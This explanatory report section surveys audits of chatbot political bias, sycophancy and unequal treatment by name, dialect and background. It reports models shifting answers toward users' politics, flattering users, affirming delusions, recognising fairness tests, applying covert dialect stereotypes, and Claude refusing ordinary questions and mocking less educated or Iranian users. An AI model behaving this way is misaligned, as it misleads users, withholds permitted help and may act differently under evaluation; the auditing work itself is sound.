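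### OpenAI's estimate of one answer in 10,000

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers more kinds of fault. The company chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, from an emotionally charged liberal one, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies for five things:

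- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The second item is political sycophancy, which the Post's test could not detect because its questions came without a user's opinion attached.

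The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. A model that defers to users and leans left would behave like this, because the two tendencies reinforce each other on liberal questions and oppose each other on conservative ones.

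OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, or fewer than 100,000 in every billion. The percentage is low partly because the total includes answers about recipes, homework and code. If one message in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones, or 10% if only one in 1,000 were political.

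Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the Post's. If 80% of answers to questions like the Post's were biased, the overall share of biased answers would pass 0.01% once such questions made up more than one message in 8,000, and people probably ask them more often than that. The likelier explanation is that the two tests counted different things. The Post counted any short answer that gave only one side. OpenAI's grader scored answers at their normal length, and even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so "signs of bias" must mean a score above some cut-off. The model had also changed between the two tests.

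### When a language model does the grading

Both companies used their own models as graders, which may miss biases they share with the models being tested. For example, if a model describes a tax policy in one party's vocabulary as though it were neutral, the same model may also grade the answer as neutral.

Anthropic checked for this by using other graders. Its main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 about the even-handedness of 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because most pairs pass and chance alone would therefore produce high agreement. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two models trained on much the same internet text could make the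 same mistakes.

The graders' disagreements matter most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer politely called the issue complex but never did what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs, as well as pairs in which one side received a better argued or better organised answer. Llama's 66% therefore partly reflects how strictly Claude applied the grading instructions. Claude's stricter grading seems better, because paired prompts should expose a vague reply to one side.

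Graders can also be politically slanted. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to place news articles on the political spectrum and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two answers against written instructions is easier than this task, so the error rates don't apply directly to grading. But a grader that made the same errors would see left-wing slant in balanced answers and miss some far-right slant.

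The Post's short answers were an advantage here because a person can classify 30 words quickly and reliably, and anyone who doubts the result can read the answers. Auditors who want thousands of long, realistic texts have little choice but to use a model to classify them.

### Swedish essays

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an analysis, a speech or a social media caption, each in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version. They gave each model all 24,717 resulting prompts, for 148,302 in all, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the responses on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

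On the neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model. Grok did so on nine. This ranking is very different from the one in the American tests.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul: short answers to direct questions | 80% left-leaning only | Over 90% both sides | More left-only than right-only |
| Anthropic: even-handedness across pairs | 89% | 97% | 96% |
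| Bruinsma and colleagues: issues with mainly balanced texts | 77 of 107 | 43 of 107 | 9 of 107 |

Length may be part of the reason. The Swedish prompts allowed answers of several hundred words, enough for OpenAI's model to include arguments it would drop from a 30-word reply. But length can't be the only reason, because Americans had also found OpenAI's models the most slanted when the answers were longer. The task matters too, since a request for an analysis calls for a survey of the arguments rather than the verdict expected from a question like "Should the electoral college be abolished?" The model versions, language and issues also differed. Giving the same models the same questions at several lengths would show how much each factor contributes.

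The "neutral" prompts behind the Swedish figures word the task in a way that invites support for the proposal, such as by requesting an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This may be why no model wrote mainly opposing texts on any issue. A model's score, from −2 (against) to +2 (for), therefore reflects both its political lean and its readiness to argue for whatever the prompt contains.

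Two proposals on gender help to separate a model's tendency to support any proposal (*a*) from its lean towards the progressive side (*l*). A model should score *a* + *l* on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and *a* − *l* on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.827 and +0.789, which gives *a* = 0.81 and *l* = 0.02, so they mostly went along with the prompt and hardly leaned either way. Grok scored −0.459 and +1.922, which gives *a* = 0.73 and *l* = −1.19, a strong conservative lean. The calculation is rough because the two proposals aren't exact opposites, but the difference between Grok and the other models is too large to be explained by wording.

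Grok also differed from the other chatbots on migration and crime. It scored +1.216 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, where the others averaged −0.034. Like Model A, Grok followed instructions in either direction, though its default was conservative. It wrote in favour on 93.2% of the favourable prompts and against on 97.0% of the unfavourable ones.

A single answer would have been a poor guide to how a chatbot handled an issue. Across the 77 tasks on a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 balanced ones, and refused three times.

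All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the evidence for a preference is weak. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The measure also favours parties that avoid strong answers. The researchers coded each party's position as ±1 (mild) or ±2 (strong), so a model that wrote only balanced texts, and scored zero throughout, would be at a distance of 1 from a party that always answered mildly and 2 from one that always answered strongly.

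For similar reasons, the title of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) is a little too reassuring. A score near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts whose scores cancel out. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's results to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That is plausible, but scoring texts cannot identify the cause. The researchers also hadn't finished checking the AI classifier against human judgment.

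### Danish voting advice

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, questionnaires like the Swedish ones. The models' positions were in the centre or left of centre, close to those of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. This is the older kind of test, which forces models to take a position, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would discuss an issue at length.

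A second experiment used a question closer to one that voters might ask. The team created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, although one would expect every sizeable party to suit some voters best when the answers came from real candidates.

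The parties this bias favours come from across the political spectrum, and they are not the ones closest to the models' own answers. Correcting a model's average lean might therefore leave its voting advice just as skewed against the same parties.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

A chatbot can also favour a side through the sources it cites, but OpenAI left web search out of its test, and the Swedish and Danish researchers looked only at the models' own text.

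On 25 September 2026, Politico published an audit of chatbot citations by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts put election questions to seven chatbots and checked the answers for links to 12 partisan sites that present themselves as local news, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text itself.

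ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7%, Meta AI at 37.5% and Grok at 29.2%. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 and Grok in seven. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the chatbots between them could easily change with another set of questions.

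Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so a search engine with no political preference could have produced the same imbalance. The analysts also chose questions that involved these sites, so the combined 48.2% is a poor estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

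NPR found the same weakness in ChatGPT a month later, when it asked about competitive House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 answers, about half, cited a network of sites promoting Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of the site's stories were about McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran it.

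## Audits of how answers change with the user

Most audits send their questions without any conversation history, so they can't detect a slant that depends on who is asking. To look for one, researchers have used real people's accounts, simulated users, or told the model which side the user is on. Most found that answers shift towards the user's politics, though the size of the shift ranges from barely perceptible to a complete change of position. A newspaper analysis instead found that chatbots draw hardliners towards the centre. All these studies examined what chatbots write, and none measured whether real users changed their opinions.

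### ChatGPT in 160 people's own accounts

The most realistic audit took place in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, but the researchers did not pass this information on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news, and whom to vote for if the user cared most about a particular issue, such as the cost of living.

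The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received the four answers together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose each answer scores −1 or +1 with equal probability and memory has no effect. An answer with memory and one without it will match half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so the average gap is 1. An auditor who asked only once in each setting would wrongly attribute that gap to memory. But two answers from the same setting also differ by 1 on average, and subtracting this gap from the first gives the correct effect of memory,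 which is zero.

However, the subtraction can understate a real effect. If memory raised every score in this example by 0.5, the four possible gaps between settings would be 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which average 1.25. The excess would be 0.25, half the true shift.

In the real data, an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and the effect was largest for questions about news. This figure doesn't show direction, so the researchers also checked the answers against each participant's party. Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 SD towards the participant's own side. If it moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers equally, the gap between them would widen by about 0.2 SD, or less than 0.2 points.

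An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every answer moves slightly, or that one in 30 moves by three points. At least one answer did move by three points, when a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off, but with memory on ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate and the rating was −3. In the other published example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs asked whom to vote for. The rating went from −1.5 to 0, so memory removed a Democratic slant without adding a Republican one.

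The judges found only two explicit recommendations among 576 answers to voting questions. Both came when memory was on, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time if memory made no difference. Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

These results are preliminary, and people willing to install such an extension may not be typical users. The comparison also misses any tailoring based on a user's name or location, which the model often has access to even with memory off. The judges cannot have been completely blind if some answers mentioned details of the user's life.

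### Simulated users who argue their case

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots accommodated users much more when the users argued. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five characters ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. Each character discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok, arguing for its views without naming its ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots converged on the user's initial views in 60–90% of conversations.

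DeepSeek was told to try to convince the other chatbot, then end the chat with one codeword if it had succeeded and another if it never would. The success rate, which therefore depends on DeepSeek's own judgement, ranged from 50% to 98% across the 15 combinations of character and tone. It measures whether a chatbot appears to give way under sustained argument, not how it answers a voter's single question.

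Some of the characters' positions were also easy to accept. The mainstream conservative believed that "elections should be secure, transparent, and trusted by both parties", and the mainstream liberal believed that doctors and regulators should decide whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

The factual questions at the end of each chat are a better test, because their wording was the same for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it in over 85% of its answers to the centrist and liberal characters, but in only about 60–70% of those to the right-wing populist. Otherwise it typically hedged, for instance by acknowledging "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. It almost always answered no when asked whether vaccines do more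 harm than good, whatever the character's politics, and its explanation of global warming did not vary with ideology. The characters therefore got mostly the same facts, with different emphasis on one disputed subject.

Recommendations varied more. If a chatbot ignored politics, each of the five characters would receive about 20% of its recommendations for any author. Grok gave 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing writer, to the progressive activist, and ChatGPT gave 66% of its George Orwell recommendations to the right-wing populist. The progressive activist also received 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions for health-food restaurants. This tailoring follows cultural stereotypes, and for books it could narrow what people read. *AI Pandering* also reports that some replies encouraged users to act on their political views.

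Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because DeepSeek expresses an ideology more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore also analysed 7,674 political conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"), leaving out chats where the user had asked for a particular viewpoint. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average.

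Real users' wording carries over into the replies. But a chatbot can repeat a user's terms and still disagree. For example, a reply explaining that "voter fraud" is very rare would count as conservative on this measure.

### One sentence about the user's politics

Other researchers tell the model the user's politics directly. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. For each statement, the model had to choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), and write nothing else. The score for each pair is the model's agreement with the right-wing statement minus its agreement with the left-wing one, so it ranges from −4 to +4. The researchers ran the test with an empty system prompt, then with one sentence saying that the user identified with the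 left or with the right.

All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's politics. With no information about the user, 20 of them scored to the left of the midpoint, but most crossed to the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions. *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern with invented German voters.

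In the Brazilian study, a model that agrees equally with two opposing statements scores zero, so one that agrees with everything appears perfectly steady. This makes the study's ranking of models less informative. Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed least with the user, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, so it must have endorsed both sides of at least 80% of the pairs. Its steadiness may therefore reflect a tendency to agree with most statements rather than resistance to the user's influence.

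The cue was also artificial because the sentence about the user was the only thing in the system prompt, and a model could easily have treated it as a hint about which answer to choose. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, writes that the models omit facts that conflict with the user's view, but the experiment did not test this, since one-word verdicts can't show what a full reply would leave out. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, advises users to ask explicitly for the arguments on both sides.

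Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put the cue about the user in the question itself, beginning some questions with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". From July to November 2024 the team, based mainly at MIT and Stanford, sent 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day. They collected 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

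To compare so many answers, the researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They calculated the distance between the lists for different stated identities. Every tested model's answers varied with the stated identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most, and GPT-4's generally varied least. Answers about candidates varied more than answers about how elections work.

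This distance measures how much two answers differ, regardless of political direction. Adding "As a Democrat, you may be interested in" to an otherwise identical answer would increase it, but so would an ordinary change of wording. Some models' answers to the same question also varied from day to day, even after the researchers turned off the usual randomness. The study shows that a short cue can change an answer, but not that the new answer favours the user's party. All 12 models date from before July 2024.

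### Agreeing with users and adopting their perspective

Two kinds of sycophancy are easy to confuse in these audits. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, such as assuring users they did nothing wrong when they did. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. A chatbot that explains a tax cut to a conservative entirely in terms of economic freedom shows perspective sycophancy even if it never tells the user they are right.

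To measure both, the researchers had 38 American students use GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks as they would normally use a chatbot. The students sent about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave this history to several models, either in full or condensed into a memory profile, and compared their answers with and without it.

The agreement test used ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each, the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if the answer never suggested that the user had done something wrong. With no history, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 mini. Adding a memory profile raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT-5.1.

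Part of the increase was unrelated to the user. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points when it was given a student's full conversations, and by 9 points when it was given unrelated conversations of the same length with no personal details. The memory profile may have had a much larger effect because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. If so, a company could reduce this kind of sycophancy by changing the instruction, without deleting anything from memory.

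The students rated short explanations of government policies on a four-point scale, according to how closely each reflected their own politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini wrote one explanation with the student's history and one without. On average, the history made no significant difference, but it did matter when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred those politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all.

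When the researchers asked the models to describe each student's politics, Claude's description was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT-4.1 mini's for 71%. Many people's conversations with ChatGPT probably reveal little about how they vote, which may help explain why the average shift in the Princeton audit was so small. A study of 38 students could not reliably detect a shift of that size.

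### The case that chatbots moderate hardliners

For *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots using tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, all four nudged people at both extremes towards more moderate positions, even when the chatbot had information about the user's leanings.

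James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). The "people" were language models, half of which had survey-based instructions about what to believe. Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion as 80% of the original position plus 20% of the chatbot's. The 20% came from a study in which researchers told models to persuade people, so it may not apply to ordinary conversations. Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. This objection is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after an adjustment for sycophancy.

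Averaging the user's position with the chatbot's is a serious weakness, because it makes moderation almost inevitable. A user at −3 on the left–right scale from −5 to +5 ends at 0.8 × −3 + 0.2 × 0 = −2.4 if the chatbot answers at 0. If the chatbot moves halfway towards the user and answers at −1.5, the user still ends closer to the centre, at −2.7. If it copies the user exactly, the user's position doesn't change. The formula can make a user more extreme only if the chatbot's answer is more extreme than the user's position.

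The analysis is therefore evidence that chatbots express more moderate positions than hardliners do, but not that hardliners become more moderate after reading the chatbots' answers. A real user might ignore the chatbot's overall position and remember only the arguments for their own side, which only experiments on people can test.

### Why the results differ

Burn-Murdoch's result and the Princeton one are compatible, because a chatbot can shift its slant towards each user and still give hardliners answers less extreme than their own views. Suppose a chatbot answers at −0.5 when it has no information about the user. With memory on, it answers at −0.7 for a user at −3 and at −0.3 for a user at +3. It has moved towards both users, as the Princeton researchers found, but both answers are still far more moderate than the users' own positions.

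The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' designs.

| Study | User | Political cue | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms+Elections Project | 160 real people | Whatever ChatGPT remembered | Shift in slant |
| Jain and colleagues | 38 real students | Two weeks of conversation | Ratings by the students |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Characters played by DeepSeek | Sustained argument | Agreement, as judged by DeepSeek |
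| Soares and colleagues | None | One sentence in the system prompt | Choice of five answers |
| Cen and colleagues | None | Phrase in the question | Difference between texts |
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated survey respondents | Views taken from a survey | Position relative to the user's |

The strength of the cue probably matters most. An invented populist who argues about elections for several rounds leaves little doubt about its politics, as does a sentence that states them. A chatbot's memory of a real user may contain only a weak cue, such as one remark about petrol prices among years of recipes and spreadsheets. Bisbee and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's wording became slightly more similar to the user's as a conversation went on. The Princeton figures are the best guide for someone who asks an occasional question about an election, but they may be too low for someone who argues about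 politics with a chatbot every evening.

Results also depend on what an audit measures. Persuading a chatbot to concede a point is easier than changing which party its explanations favour, and in the student study, agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy did not rise together. An agreement rate such as 60–90% can't be converted into standard deviations of slant, so comparing the two directly makes little sense.

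Several studies used GPT-4o or older systems, while the Princeton team tested ChatGPT in November 2026. GPT-5.1's agreement did not rise significantly, which suggests that newer models may respond less to a user's history, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

Developer access and the consumer product can give different results. Developer access lets researchers send thousands of questions automatically, but it lacks product features such as the usual system prompt and memory. Soares and colleagues relied on it, and Jain and colleagues had to build a substitute for commercial memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, instead gave ChatGPT invented political personas through its own memory and custom instructions. The answers still shifted with the persona's politics, so this kind of tailoring also occurs with the product's own features.

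*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the versions that OpenAI offers through developer access for testing the chatbot's behaviour. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted half of the conversations into the website by hand, and the other half went through developer access.

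GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through developer access as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the gap was smaller. The researchers used temporary chats on the website, so remembered conversations are unlikely to explain either gap. When they retested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

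These gaps were measured for delusion, so their size may differ for political slant. But because the gaps changed direction, researchers can't correct results from developer access by a fixed amount. The same audit could overstate a problem in one version of ChatGPT and understate it in the next.

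## Audits of unequal treatment by name, dialect and background

To check whether a chatbot serves some groups worse than others, auditors compare its answers to matched pairs of requests that differ only in a cue to the person's identity. On current models, tests that vary only a name find very small gaps or none, while tests that vary the dialect often find larger ones. These audits don't measure how the answers affect what users believe.

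### How a matched-pair audit works

Suppose a user writes, "I'm Connor. My landlord is keeping my $900 deposit because of a stain that was there when I moved in. What can I do?" An auditor sends this message, then sends it again with the name DeShawn. The reply to Connor gives the legal deadline for returning deposits and includes a draft letter threatening a small-claims case. The reply to DeShawn suggests staying calm and talking to the landlord.

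Comparing one answer to each version of a prompt proves little, because answers vary from one try to the next, so the auditor has to repeat both versions many times. If a chatbot mentions small-claims court in 62% of 1,000 answers to Connor and 58% of 1,000 answers to DeShawn, the gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 8.3. Because that interval includes zero, even 2,000 answers would leave it unclear whether the gap was real.

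The auditor also needs many names, because a name such as DeShawn may suggest an age or an income as well as a race. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a test with 36 names in which models decided how much money to invest. In 13 of 16 runs, leaving out a single name could reverse a gap between names of different origins. These gaps were all small, at 0.10 standard deviations or less.

The audit method comes from labour economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding ones.

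### Names

In 2024 OpenAI applied the method to the names of ChatGPT users, which the product can store in memory. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tested six models on 66 tasks, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. A language model judged whether differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The overall quality of answers did not depend on the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. In one example, a user asked an older model for simple "ECE" projects. The model interpreted this as early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and as electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

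OpenAI used a version of this test on GPT-5.6 in 2026, with more than 600 prompts and only male and female names. It chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, then divided the score by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That divisor may not suit every model. The choice of prompts also favours newer models in any comparison with GPT-4o mini, because prompts chosen for producing bias in one model will usually produce less in another.

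Independent tests also find little effect from names. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The simulated users asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether their employer was breaking the law. When only a stored first name changed, average answers to Black and White users were almost the same.

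Other researchers test how models make decisions about applicants rather than how they answer users. Some earlier audits of this kind found that models favoured minority applicants, while others found that models penalised them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, a difference too small to establish a preference. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect in the study.

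A model may behave well because a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications together under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked openly what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality. This cut the share of such descriptions to 2%, and the researchers still found no significant gap between the names. The equal rankings in the first test are weak evidence of either fairness or caution, because the models also gave equal rankings to applications that differed only in a hobby.

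Models do show preferences between names when they have no other information. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested six models that run on a user's own computer by having them fill blanks in sentences with one of two first names. Across 300,000 choices, the models tended to pick names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, and gender had the largest effect. This is consistent with the hiring result, because a slight preference can decide a choice between two names alone but have no visible effect when the model also has a work history to read.

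### Dialect

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in AAE or standard American English and measured which words the models were likely to use to describe the writer. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, and no prompt mentioned race.

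The five words GPT-4 associated most strongly with the tweets in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". These are the model's covert stereotype of African Americans, which appears when a text only hints at the group. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the top five words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", which are the model's stated stereotype.

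The covert stereotypes also affected hypothetical decisions. Hofmann and colleagues set up trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models preferred a conviction for 68.7% of AAE texts and 62.1% of standard English ones. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they preferred the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of standard English ones. They also linked AAE to jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English to jobs such as professor and economist. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general aversion to non-standard writing could not explain the pattern. Because real courts do not decide guilt from a tweet alone, the figures are evidence of an association in the models and not a forecast of verdicts.

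The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later work does not clearly show that the problem has gone. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, names made almost no difference to the advice, but translating the requests into AAE often changed it, though not always to the AAE speaker's disadvantage. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that models linked AAE tweets to racial stereotypes more strongly when judging them next to standard English versions. Extra training reduced the average gap for some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but not reliably in direct comparisons. Neither study repeated the earlier study's trial experiment, so it is unknown whether the gap in convictions has narrowed.

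### Why a model can reject a stereotype and still apply it

A language model can express different opinions of the same group depending on the prompt, and RLHF changes its answers most on the kinds of prompt that raters have scored. Raters readily mark down an insulting answer to "What are African Americans like?" but have less reason to notice when a model links a dialect to a low-paid job.

Under the RLHF formula, tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), so it can change a model's answer to a direct question without changing its response to dialect. Suppose a pretrained model gives "lazy" three times the probability of "clever", both on the direct question and after a tweet in African American English (AAE), and β is 0.1. If the reward model scores "clever" 0.4 higher on the direct question, tuning multiplies its relative odds by e⁴, or about 55, making "clever" about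 18 times as likely as "lazy". If the reward model scores the two words equally after the AAE tweet, "lazy" stays three times as likely. In real training the two effects are less separate, because what a model learns on one prompt partly carries over to others.

Hofmann and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the stated stereotypes rose from −0.22 to +1.05, while that of the covert ones did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). They describe this as teaching models to hide their racism, but the result does not require concealment, since training changed the answers to one kind of prompt and left the answers to the other nearly the same.

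*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues showing that reward models often give lower scores to texts in African American English (AAE) and are about 4% less accurate on them.

Naming a group doesn't always make a model's answer more polite. Kondapally and colleagues found that bias grew when the prompt named a tweet's dialect, and Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for German dialects. One possible reason is that developers have trained models heavily on questions about race and much less on questions about dialect speakers.

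A model can treat a group differently without recognising it. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 7B never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its advice changed with dialect more than any other model's did. Telling such a model to ignore race would probably do little, because it is responding to the wording.

### Education, fluency and country

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography,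 and the largest drop was for users who were both. Results on the science questions were better overall, and GPT-4's small decline was not significant.

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. GPT-4 hardly refused anyone. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks for some less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for others. Country of origin mattered much less for highly educated users, though Claude still performed worse for Iranians.

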